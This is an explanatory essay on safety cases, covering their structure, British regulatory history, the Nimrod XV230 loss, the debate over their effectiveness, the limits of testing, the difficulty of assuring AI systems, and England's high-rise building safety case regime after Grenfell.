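# AI in High-Consequence Roles Where Safety Cases Are Not Customary, and How Assurance Can Be Adopted There

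## What a safety case is and how to tell whether a sector has one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, and an independent reviewer, often a regulator, examines it. British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms must have one. Safety cases are one form of assurance, which means providing justified confidence that a system has the properties claimed for it.

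Artificial intelligence (AI) now has roles of comparable consequence in sectors where safety cases were never customary. Software helps to decide who gets a loan, which benefit claimants are investigated for fraud and when a driverless car should brake. Some of these sectors have strong checks of another kind, and some have very few. A document's title doesn't reliably show how strong a sector's checks are, so it helps to know what a safety case consists of.

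### Claim, argument and evidence

*Safety cases*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) guide for inspectors, divides the reasoning into three parts. Claims are assertions that someone can verify. Evidence consists of test results, calculations and operating records. The argument connects the evidence to the claims, and people tend to leave it out. *Safety cases for digital health innovations* (Sujan and Habli, 2021) compares a safety case to the discussion in a research paper, where the researchers explain the value and limits of their results.

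A care home resident with little feeling in her legs may not notice that her bath water is scalding, and may not be able to climb out. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Here, it is water above, say, 44 °C coming out of the tap during a bath. A thermostatic valve mixes hot and cold water to keep the temperature under that limit.

The claim is that this bath does not deliver scalding water while staff are bathing a resident. As evidence, the home has the manufacturer's test report for the valve, the plumber's installation record and six months of weekly temperature readings. Suppose the manufacturer tested a new valve in soft water, but the home has hard water, which leaves limescale that can jam a valve. The test report then supports only a claim about the design. The weekly readings have to support the claim that this valve still works, and they can do so only if limescale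 takes much longer than a week to jam it. If the valve can jam within days, the home needs a carer to check the temperature before every bath, or a second device that cuts off the flow. A file with all three documents but no argument linking them to the claim would look complete without revealing this problem.

Real cases can run to several hundred pages, so engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. The usual method in Britain is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering body, now maintains the definition in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). For the bath, the diagram would go like this:

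- At the top is a rectangle, the goal, which holds the main claim: "The bath delivers no scalding water during assisted bathing."
- Beside it, a box with rounded ends gives the context: which bath, which residents, and 44 °C as the meaning of "scalding".
- Below the goal, a parallelogram states the strategy, here to argue separately about the valve's design, its installation and its condition between checks.
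- Three smaller goals hang from the strategy, one for each of those topics.
- Under each smaller goal is a circle, which GSN calls a solution. It refers to the evidence: the test report, the installation record, the temperature log.
- An oval marked A, attached to the goal about the valve's condition, records the assumption that limescale needs much longer than a week to jam the valve.

Adelard, a firm that makes software for drawing such diagrams, defines an assumption as a supporting proposition that has no support of its own in the argument, so the ovals are a good place for a sceptical reader to start. In *Goal structuring notation and claim trees*, its guidance for defence projects, the UK Ministry of Defence wants each goal to be a single statement that is either true or false, such as "The valve keeps the water below 44 °C" rather than "Valve testing". ONR tells its inspectors not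 to insist on any particular notation, as long as the logic and the evidence are there.

### From Windscale to the railways

Britain adopted safety cases mostly after disasters. A fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced licences and with them the duty to produce a safety case. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces this history across six industries. It also reports that when the electricity board wanted to build an American type of reactor, the public inquiry that opened in 1983 relied largely on the pre-construction safety case and took almost two years.

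The Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, and after Lord Cullen's public inquiry the government made safety cases compulsory offshore. Cullen wanted operators to write them mainly to assure themselves that they had looked for dangers systematically, and secondarily to satisfy the regulator.

An escalator fire at King's Cross in 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988 changed how the railway industry assessed risk. Privatisation then split the railway among many companies, and the Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994 were partly a response to this. Under the regulations, the company in charge of the track reviewed and approved the train operators' safety cases. Similarly, the supplier that builds an AI system and the deployer that puts it into use are often different organisations, and each has information the other needs.

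Cullen's order of priorities has been hard to keep. In June 2026 ONR replaced two of its guides with a single shorter one. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) explains that the regulator wants safety cases to go back to being working documents for operators, rather than paperwork for the regulator's benefit. The industry with the longest experience of safety cases still has to correct for this, so newcomers should expect to do the same. Whether safety cases reduce accidents at all is also disputed, and the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft intensified that dispute.

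### Risk assessments, standards and certificates

People often use "safety case" loosely to mean a risk assessment, compliance with a standard, or certification. The bath example shows how these differ from one another and from a safety case. A risk assessment lists scalding as a danger, estimates its likelihood and severity, and names the valve as the control. Compliance with a standard means that the valve meets a published specification, which a committee wrote without knowing anything about this home's water. Certification is an outside body's formal statement that the valve, or its manufacturer, meets such a standard. The home could have all three while the valve is jammed with limescale. A safety case uses them as evidence for a claim about this particular bath and these residents.

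It would be wrong to conclude that certification is second best. Aviation and medical devices often rely on certification against standards more than on a safety case as such, and aviation's record is excellent. Sujan and colleagues point out that regulators certify aircraft without requiring safety cases, and that accident rates are extremely low. (Safety cases are more at home on the ground, in air traffic services.)

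What the certificate covers may be part of the explanation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, note that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane. An aviation certificate therefore covers the setting in which the software is used, which a general product standard does not. They add that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check the software against its specification. The failures came earlier, when engineers missed a hazard or wrote a poor safety requirement. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the designers had not dealt with the consequences of a fault in a single sensor.

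Practice is more mixed for medical devices. Sujan and Habli count more than a thousand standards, several hundred of which serve regulatory purposes, and many of these address a single hazard, such as electric shock. A manufacturer can meet every relevant standard without having to explain how together they make the device safe. Sujan and Habli think this makes approval less transparent and weakens confidence in it. Infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a vein, are an exception. After many reported incidents, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that manufacturers submit an assurance case for them, first in a 2010 draft and then in a 2014 final version. As of 2021, nobody had evaluated whether this reduced harm to patients.

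### Setting a goal, and deciding what is safe enough

Regulators can write prescriptive or goal-setting safety rules. A prescriptive rule for the bath would be "fit this type of valve and test it weekly". A goal-setting rule would be "protect residents from scalding, and show us that you have". Safety cases usually go with goal-setting rules, because the operator has to supply the proof. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* for safety documentation describes most nuclear licence conditions as goal-setting, with the specifics left to the operator.

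Prescriptive rules suit equipment that everyone understands, and compliance with them is easier to inspect. But committees write them from past experience, so they become outdated when technology changes quickly. That is a fair reason to set goals for AI instead. Under goals, someone at the regulator must be able to tell a good argument from a bad one, and Sujan and colleagues found that both regulators and companies needed training before they could handle safety cases sensibly. Standards also remain relevant, because an operator that departs from a relevant standard has to argue for doing so.

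A goal also needs a stopping point, since nobody can remove all risk. British law uses "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), an idea that goes back to a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee. The operator must reduce a risk unless the sacrifice in money, time or effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a measure is still compulsory if the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the benefit. In practice regulators think of three bands: risks that society will not accept whatever the benefit, risks too small to need further work, and the risks in between, where the ALARP argument mainly applies.

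If a £150 cut-off device for the bath would halve the remaining chance of a scald, the home should fit it. If the same improvement required rebuilding the hot-water system for £200,000, the home could refuse, but it would have to write down why. Some people object to this reasoning on ethical grounds, since it accepts accidents that somebody could have prevented. British Rail faced that objection, and heavy criticism, when it decided not to fit an automatic train protection system across its network after calculating that the system would cost far more than it was worth. ALARP is even harder to apply to harms other than physical injury, because there is no settled way to price a benefit wrongly withdrawn or a job application wrongly rejected.

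### The five elements

A sector can have the substance of a safety case without the name, as aviation does, and it can have the name without the substance. Five elements make a usable test:

1. **Hazards listed for a stated use.** Someone has written down what could go wrong for particular users in particular operating conditions, usually in a hazard log, which also records the causes, the controls and the people responsible.
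2. **A written argument.** It explains why the evidence shows that the controls are good enough. ONR expects it to admit its own weak points and uncertainties.
3. **Independent assessment.** A competent person or body with no stake in the approval has checked the argument and tried to find holes in it.
4. **An approval point with power to refuse.** Someone can stop the system from operating. In the nuclear industry this comes up repeatedly, because ONR expects an adequate case before a project moves from one stage to the next, for instance from design to construction.
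5. **Monitoring that updates the argument.** The operator watches the system in use and revises the case when the facts change. Nuclear operators also carry out a full review, normally at least every ten years.

Sujan and Habli cite an Australian report with a different list of five elements for safety case regimes in general: an established framework for managing risk, a legal duty to make the case to a regulator, a competent and independent regulator, workforce involvement, and a general duty of care on the operator. The first three overlap heavily with the elements above, but the last two do not. Leaving the workforce out of the elements above is a serious omission, because the carer who runs the bath every morning will probably know that the valve sticks long before the manager does.

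AI now has high-consequence roles in a good many sectors where some of the five are missing or weak:

- **Hospital software:** programs help to read scans and flag patients at risk; England's health service requires safety cases but enforces the rule only in part.
- **Driverless vehicles:** software does the driving on public roads, and whether anyone must approve a written argument first depends on the place.
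- **Banking:** models score borrowers and flag fraud under strong validation rules, which fit generative AI badly.
- **Power and water:** software can forecast demand and adjust equipment, and the guidance is mainly about security.
- **Welfare:** risk scores pick out claimants for investigation, sometimes with no outside check beforehand.
- **Policing:** face recognition and risk scores direct officers towards particular people, often with no outside approval of the tool.
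- **Hiring:** software ranks and rejects applicants, and where a law requires an audit it tends to cover discrimination alone.
- **Emergency calls:** software can help to judge how urgent a call is, and a wrong answer can delay an ambulance.
- **Consumer chatbots:** people in distress use them for emotional support, which may not be a use that the maker has stated or analysed.
- **AI developers:** companies that build general-purpose models mostly judge the safety of their own products.

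High-rise housing in England is a useful comparison for all of these, because the law there required landlords to write safety cases, which they had no tradition of doing.

### Why AI is hard to assure

Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers assure a system such as an autopilot. The engineers define its environment, including the weather, the sensors and the people. They state what the system must achieve there, look for ways it could cause harm, and write safety requirements to prevent them. They check that the requirements cover these hazards, and repeat the process if a fix has created a new one. Then they specify how the system will work, build it and verify it against the specification. The assurance case combines all this to support the decision to put the aircraft into service.

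The later part of that sequence does not work for machine learning. Engineers train the system on examples and do not write down what it should do with every input, so they have no full specification to check it against. They also cannot inspect the trained system and follow how it reaches each answer. That leaves black-box methods, in which engineers supply inputs and examine the outputs. These include random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), which Bloomfield and Rushby judge to give very low confidence.

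General-purpose models also make the earlier part of a safety case difficult. The developer of a large language model does not know whether a customer will use it to summarise legal contracts or to answer suicidal teenagers, so it cannot define the environment or list the hazards with any completeness. Deployers can do this for their own use, but they did not build the model and may know little about it. Chatbot users also need no training, unlike the operators of many critical systems.

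The valve in the bath wears out slowly and in ways that plumbers understand, but an AI system's behaviour can shift when its supplier retrains it or when incoming data no longer resemble its training data. A deployer may have built its whole safety argument on an earlier version.

One remedy is to rely less on the part of the system that nobody can explain. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, which are simpler devices that check the main system while it runs and step in when it leaves safe limits. The cut-off on the bath is a guard. It only has to check that the water is below 44 °C, which is easy with a thermometer and requires no theory of limescale. Many AI uses have no equivalent of the thermometer. For example, checking that a reply to a grieving person will do no harm is about as hard as writing a good reply.

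### How much testing would be enough

If people cannot explain a system, they may hope to test it until they trust it. A short calculation shows how much trust testing can justify. Suppose the trials are independent and each has the same unknown probability of failure. If that probability were p, the chance of completing n trials without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance would be smaller for any system more likely to fail.

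To claim with confidence C that the failure probability is at most p, a tester needs a clean run so long that a system failing at rate p would manage it with a probability of only 1 − C. So the tester sets (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C and takes logarithms of both sides, which gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For 95% confidence and small p, the number of clean trials needed is roughly 3/p, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p.

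| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Clean trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

The top rows are within reach of an ordinary test programme. The bottom row is close to what aviation demands, where a target for critical failures can be less than one in a billion per hour of flight. If each hour counts as a trial, demonstrating this would take some 340,000 years of running without failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that the reliability society wants from its most critical software is often near or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability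 and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but also acknowledges how hard it is to show ultra-high reliability that way.

Few AI systems need a failure rate as low as aviation's, but heavy use can require a rate closer to it. A chatbot that holds a million conversations a day and fails in one of every thousand fails a thousand times a day.

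The formula can also understate the testing needed, because it assumes that trials resemble real use, that someone notices every failure, and that trials are independent. A thousand versions of the same question are not independent trials. If one failure occurs, the number of trials needed at 95% confidence rises from about 3/p to about 4.7/p. The count applies only to the version tested, so it restarts after an update unless there is a good argument that the old results still apply.

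## The Nimrod aircraft and the dispute over whether safety cases work

The Nimrod, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft, had a safety case when one caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006. Critics often cite the accident as evidence against safety cases. Supporters reply that a competent safety case would have prevented it. Sectors considering safety cases need to know which side is right, and whether safety cases have reduced accidents anywhere.

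### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was flying a routine mission over Helmand province. After it refuelled in mid-air, a fire broke out in a lower fuselage bay that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. All 14 people on board died. An RAF board of inquiry concluded that fuel had probably collected in the bay and that a duct carrying hot air had ignited it.

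The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and traced the danger to three design decisions. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added an air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. After that, stray fuel could touch pipes at 400 degrees.

Regulations of September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the successor to both manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005.

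One hazard on the list, H73, was a fire started by the hot duct. Haddon-Cave's executive summary, which the training firm Parallel Project Training reproduces in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, gives a full account of how H73 was mishandled. BAE Systems did not assess H73 properly and left it "Open" and "Unclassified". It left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the work, and Haddon-Cave concluded that it deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The MOD team, which had put a fairly junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully before signing them off. QinetiQ signed them off without reading any of them. The MOD team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

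In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been taken as a warning.

The Nimrod had a list of hazards, a written case, an independent adviser and a formal sign-off, which on paper are four of the five elements. They failed largely because everyone involved assumed that the aircraft was already safe, since it had flown for 30 years. That record was weak evidence. If each year of the whole fleet's flying counts as one trial in the formula for clean trials, 30 years without such a fire rule out, at 95% confidence, only a rate worse than about one fire every ten years. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about 12 years old in 2001, so for aircraft with that equipment the record ruled out only a rate worse than about one fire every four or five years.

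Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, and he believed that a careful one would have found the fire risk and saved the aircraft. He recommended that the MOD bring the work in-house, give maintainers and aircrew a major part in it, and keep a single concise case for each aircraft type. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", because the documents should be about managing risk and should not assume safety. In December 2009 the Defence Secretary told Parliament that the government would create a military aviation authority (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The military's current manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still uses the name Air System Safety Cases, though it has a chapter on the mistakes made with the Nimrod.

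Haddon-Cave's main complaint about the Nimrod safety case was that it had missed the best chance to find design flaws that predated it by decades. He also thought that military safety cases had become dangerous, because thick, glossy documents gave people a false sense of security. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* is therefore only half right when it cites his review as having found that the use of safety cases was a major contributor to the accident.

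### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the problem with safety cases is more fundamental than careless work. She set out her criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and defended it in a 2014 email discussion among safety engineers, *The Next Accident Awaits*.

Her main argument is about confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In the bath example, this engineer will collect the valve's test report, the installation record and the temperature log. An engineer asked to find out how a resident could be scalded will instead ring other care homes with hard water and ask whether their valves have jammed. Even an honest and conscientious engineer given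 the first task is unlikely to hear about the jammed valves.

Review may not solve this. Leveson thinks reviewers suffer from the same bias as authors. This is plausible because a reviewer who starts from a well-made argument mostly sees the evidence its author chose. She also thinks the method demands more expertise than regulators can realistically have.

Leveson would rather have prescriptive rules that draw on past accidents. In a later message in the same discussion, she argued that a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the company doesn't choose what to tell the regulator and can't leave out bad news. Her group's recent work emphasizes hazard analysis. A 2025 report on hospital software by Leveson and four colleagues, listed by MIT PSAS, recommends finding dangers before they cause harm and treating safety as separate from reliability. The Nimrod's duct illustrates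 the distinction, since it could carry hot air for decades without a fault and still ignite any fuel that reached it.

Some safety engineers who work with safety cases accept much of this. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, notes that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

Leveson's alternative may be open to confirmation bias too. When Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, joined the 2014 discussion, he asked why the people who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer from it just as badly. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment both to civil aviation certifiers and under safety case rules. He saw no systematic difference in how assessors approached the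 two. He did see bias in a prescriptive rule in the software part of the standard IEC 61508, which allows old software to be approved for a new use as "proven in use". He considered its requirements weak. These are one person's impressions, but the example is relevant because people believed the Nimrod was more or less "proven in use".

The history of H73 also counts against part of Leveson's argument. Someone had looked for ways the aircraft could catch fire and had written down the right one. Confirmation bias may explain why nobody worried that the hazard was still open. But a rule requiring hazard analysis would not have been enough to save XV230, because BAE Systems already had to analyse the hazards and did it badly.

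### Assurance 2.0

Another reply to Leveson is to make authors argue against their own cases. Bloomfield and Rushby agree with her that complacency and confirmation bias are the main dangers in assurance. They also find that people who write assurance cases for AI are often not sceptical enough. Their method, Assurance 2.0, includes several techniques to correct this.

The first is a strict rule that the lower claims in an argument must together guarantee the claim above them. To support the claim that no fuel can reach the Nimrod's hot duct, an engineer might make claims about each fuel pipe and coupling nearby. These guarantee the main claim only if pipes and couplings are the only possible sources of fuel, and Assurance 2.0 requires the engineer to state that as a separate claim. A reader could then ask about overflow during refuelling, which Haddon-Cave considered the most likely source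 of the fuel that burned.

Authors record objections of this kind in the argument as "defeaters", which are claims that express doubt about some part of the case, such as "fuel can overflow into the bay during refuelling". Before the case is finished, the author must refute each defeater with evidence or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay in the file so that a later reviewer with the same worry can see the answer. Authors can also start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it, or a separate team can write a counter-case for the opposite conclusion.

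Assurance 2.0 also changes how people weigh evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby want to know how much a piece of evidence adds to belief in a claim, and whether it would support the opposite claim equally well. A standard way to express this is the likelihood ratio:

probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true / probability of seeing it if the claim is false

For the bath, the claim is that the valve is working today. The manufacturer's test report from last year would look the same whether or not limescale has since jammed the valve, so the ratio is 1 and the report adds no support for this claim. Now suppose a carer measures the water this morning and finds it below 44 °C, and that a working valve gives such a reading 99% of the time and a jammed one 20% of the time. The ratio is 0.99/0.20, or about 5, so someone who had thought it 50% likely that the valve was working should now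 think it about 83% likely. These percentages are invented, and in real cases people often have to guess them. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, which examines methods for calculating confidence in a whole argument, reports little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Their inventors usually offer a plausible worked example instead of an experiment. Even without numbers, it is useful to ask whether the evidence would look the same if the claim were false.

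Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish between a measurement and the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. If a chatbot gave no dangerous answers to 5,000 test questions, concluding that it will give none to the public requires a theory of why the test questions represent what the public will ask. They think AI evaluation mostly lacks such theories.

All this makes safety cases longer, and Haddon-Cave had complained that they were already too long. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalled diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation that were yards long, and warned that complexity gives false comfort. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that software can hide the defeaters until someone wants to see them, and that evaluators should write a short statement of why the system is safe and under what conditions. This would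 help, but it relies on someone opening the full version. H73 was in effect an unresolved defeater, and people signed the safety case even though it was marked "Open".

### What researchers have measured

Evidence on whether safety cases work is thin. NASA paid for two reviews of assurance cases, a broader term that also covers properties such as security. In the first, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve examples from different fields and surveyed methods for evaluating them. Their second, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), examined effectiveness and collected seven claims about the benefits, for example that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better and make responsibilities clearer.

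*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020), by Ibrahim Habli, Rob Alexander and Richard Hawkins, points out the limits of the 2017 review. The review relied entirely on published literature, which included very little systematic research, and on interviews about people's own experience. Engineers who have spent months on a safety case may well believe that it helped, and they may be right, but an interview can't show that fewer accidents followed. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins work at the University of York, where much of the method comes from, so they have no obvious reason to disparage it, yet they call the evidence weak and warn of a crisis of legitimacy. A review for healthcare by Sujan and colleagues also noted the lack of evidence.

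Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil in 1992, after the Piper Alpha disaster, and people have used the industry's accident record to argue both for and against them. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, writes that major accidents used to recur in the North Sea and have ceased since safety cases were introduced. Leveson's 2011 paper, by contrast, names offshore oil as an industry that adopted safety cases and had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, attributes much of the attention her paper received to this bold statement.

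Both comparisons are weak evidence. Leveson compares offshore drilling with other industries, but drilling into high-pressure gas at sea would be dangerous under any rules. Zotov compares the years before 1992 with the years after, but major accidents are so rare that luck could explain the difference. Suppose a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha happened on average once every 20 years, and safety cases had no effect. The chance of 34 years without one, from 1992 to 2026, would still be e^(−34/20), or about 18%. By the 3/p rule, it would take about 60 years without one to rule out the old rate with 95% confidence.

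The timing of reforms makes the effect of safety cases harder to measure. Governments tend to change the rules just after a disaster, when the recent record looks unusually bad, so some improvement is likely whatever they do. After Piper Alpha, the government also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, and companies had strong reasons to be more careful for a while. To isolate the effect of safety cases, researchers would need a comparison group of similar oil fields that had all the other changes but no safety cases.

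Habli and his co-authors doubt that anyone will run a proper controlled trial, because companies rarely publish their safety cases or share data, and no senior manager wants to pay to assure the same system twice. They also think "do safety cases work?" is the wrong question, since hardly any safety activity has passed a trial like that. The prescriptive standards that some critics prefer have not been shown to be better value. It would be more useful to find out where a safety case does more good than spending the same money on something else.

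Habli and his co-authors sketch an example study of aircraft software. Engineers would assure the software with a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log or the documents required by DO-178C, the usual aviation software standard. Researchers would use interviews and observation to see whether the engineers understood the hazards better, then count software-related safety events over five years. Habli and his co-authors plausibly guess that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for wheel brakes on a piloted airliner, which engineers understand well, but would reduce safety events for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. If they are right, safety cases are most useful where both the task and the technology are new, as with many uses of AI. But this is a hypothesis, and the study would be expensive.

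### When safety cases fail

Supporters and critics of safety cases argue over oil rigs, but they agree on some of the problems with safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) observes that the problems Leveson lists are similar to those Haddon-Cave found.

Both sides expect a safety case to fail when its writers have settled on the conclusion before they start. Tim Kelly, a York researcher who helped develop Goal Structuring Notation, describes an "apologetic" safety case, in which engineers explain away an awkward fact because a redesign would cost too much. The temptation is strongest when the system is already in service. For such systems, Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid advised looking for the hazards that exist now and deciding which need work first, rather than reconstructing the safety case that someone should have written years ago. They also preferred the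 claim "the risks are controlled" to "the system is safe". An organisation writing its first safety case for software it has used for years should follow that advice.

Safety cases also fail when reviewers check only the paperwork. At the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector, Major Holden, complained that auditors followed paper trails without checking what people were doing on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Kelly adds that challenging an argument takes different skills from writing one, and that organisations often lack people who can do it. Leveson has a similar worry about regulators, and the problem is serious for sectors whose regulators have never read a safety case.

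The most avoidable failure is leaving out the people who operate the system. Another witness at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, an assistant chief inspector of railways, called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". Haddon-Cave found that consultants had written military safety cases for types of aircraft they had never seen. None of the aircrew or engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped to write the Nimrod safety case, and very few knew it existed.

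## High-rise housing in England: safety cases imposed on landlords

Many of the English landlords who now have to write safety cases for blocks of flats have no professional engineers or independent adviser, unlike the organisations behind the Nimrod's safety case, which had both. Some are residents who volunteered to run their own building. The housing reforms don't involve AI, but much of what went wrong could also happen with AI.

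### From Grenfell Tower to the Building Safety Act

On 14 June 2017 a fire in one flat of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block in west London, spread up the outside of the building through combustible cladding and killed 72 people. The government asked Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had chaired the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), to review building regulations and fire safety. In her final report, published in May 2018, she found that people in the industry didn't know the rules or didn't care about them, and that it was unclear who was responsible for what. Regulators often failed to use their powers, and she called the penalties "so small as to be an ineffective deterrent" (Barton-Howes, 2026, *Enforcement Powers Of The Building Safety Regulator*). Hackitt wanted whoever ran an occupied high-rise to present a safety case for it to a regulator, much as the operator of an oil platform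 does.

Parliament turned much of this into law in the Building Safety Act 2022. The duties on landlords apply to residential buildings that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high and contain at least two homes. The Act also created the Building Safety Regulator (BSR). The BSR was part of HSE until it became a separate body on 27 January 2026, according to Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026). Landlords had to register their existing buildings by the end of September 2023.

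### What a landlord has to write

The "principal accountable person" must write the safety case report. This is usually the organisation responsible for the building's structure and exterior, which may be a council, a housing association, a property company or a company run by the leaseholders. *Landlord* here means any of these.

Cascade Risk's *What the early refusal rates tell us about safety cases* summarises the duties. Section 83 of the Act requires the landlord to identify and assess the building safety risks, and section 84 requires it to take all reasonable steps to prevent them and to limit the harm if they occur. The safety case report, under section 85, brings the assessments together and explains those steps. Only the spread of fire and structural failure count as building safety risks.

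In an invented example, a landlord reports that its tower has 120 fire doors, a sprinkler system and a quarterly inspection contract. This list could be accurate and still not show whether a kitchen fire on the ninth floor would stay in the kitchen. To argue the point, the landlord would have to write that a closed flat door should hold back a fire for 30 minutes, that the last inspection found nine doors that did not close properly, and that a contractor has repaired seven of them, and then explain what protects the people near the other two. Cascade Risk, which sells help with safety cases, finds that too many of the reports it sees are lists rather than arguments.

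The landlord submits the report for approval only when BSR directs it to apply for a Building Assessment Certificate. A team from several professions then examines how the landlord assesses and manages the two dangers, how it involves residents in decisions, and how it records and reports safety incidents. The team may ask for a meeting or a demonstration of the landlord's systems. BSR can let the landlord fix a problem and still grant the certificate. A landlord that disagrees with a refusal can ask for a review and then appeal to a tribunal.

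On paper the scheme has all five elements of a safety case regime, but the approval point is weak. Adnan Al-Khatib points out in *The BSR Has Refused 31 of 37 Decided RTM Building Assessment Certificate* that a refusal does not close the building, and people go on living there while the landlord tries again.

### Nearly 2,000 buildings called in

BSR planned to assess every existing building within five years, starting with those it considered most dangerous. The first group included the tallest blocks with the most flats, blocks with aluminium composite cladding, and blocks with mains gas that were built from large concrete panels. BSR began directing landlords to apply in spring 2024. It had directed more than 1,400 by the end of the 2024–25 financial year but issued its first certificate only in January 2025, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *BSR ebulletin* (2025). Many of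 the first applicants therefore wrote their reports without a successful example to follow.

Most of the early applications failed. The Building Safety Regulator told a parliamentary committee that by 29 August 2025 it had refused 268 of the 346 applications it had assessed. *Buildings*, a written answer to Parliament by Samantha Dixon (2025), a housing minister, gives figures for 1 December that imply a refusal rate of 73%, which the trade press also reports. Another 1,224 applications were still waiting for a decision. The latest full count is in a freedom of information reply of 19 May 2026, which Brocade, Al-Khatib's building compliance software company, has reproduced.

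| Decisions up to | Granted | Refused | Share refused | Share refused since the previous row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | 78 | 268 | 77% | – | Building Safety Regulator |
| 1 December 2025 | 166 | 448 | 73% | 67% | Dixon |
| 19 May 2026 | 354 | 658 | 65% | 53% | Brocade |

The fifth column comes from subtracting each row from the next, which assumes that all three sources counted in the same way. Its figures are also hard to reconcile with BSR's July 2026 announcement that it had refused 66% of applications "so far this year". A run of approvals in December or of refusals in June could explain part of the gap, or the 66% may cover the whole period since the scheme began. Refusals have become less common overall, but it isn't clear by how much.

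Assessments have also been slow and expensive. Fire Safety Matters' *BSR to introduce “more proportionate approach” for HRB assessments* (2026) reports that they were taking twice as long as BSR had expected. Dixon put the average cost of deciding one application at £23,084, which would come to about £316 million for the 13,699 buildings on the register in May 2026. By then BSR had issued 1,012 decisions in about 16 months. At that rate the remaining buildings would take about another 17 years, although the whole programme was planned to take five.

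### Weak buildings or unpractised authors

The refusals may mean that BSR caught landlords who did not understand the dangers in their buildings, or that it was testing a skill nobody had given them time to learn.

BSR's own account mostly supports the first. It told the committee that some landlords had not properly assessed the risks, a few had not considered structural failure at all, and others had not shown that they were taking all reasonable steps. Some buildings had deficiencies so serious that several agencies had to intervene. At least some of these refusals were plainly right, because a landlord can recognise that a tower might collapse without training in safety arguments.

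The first evidence for the other reading is the guidance. BSR admits that it wrote much of its early guidance on safety cases before the Act and its regulations existed, so it explained concepts and principles rather than legally defined steps. In July 2026, more than two years after calling in the first landlords, BSR promised simplified assessment criteria and clearer guidance on what counts as a suitable structural or fire risk assessment, neither of which the first applicants had. BSR also said that it often refused applicants because they had concentrated on complying with a process rather than on managing safety effectively. That is a predictable mistake for people whose previous dealings with regulators had meant following rules.

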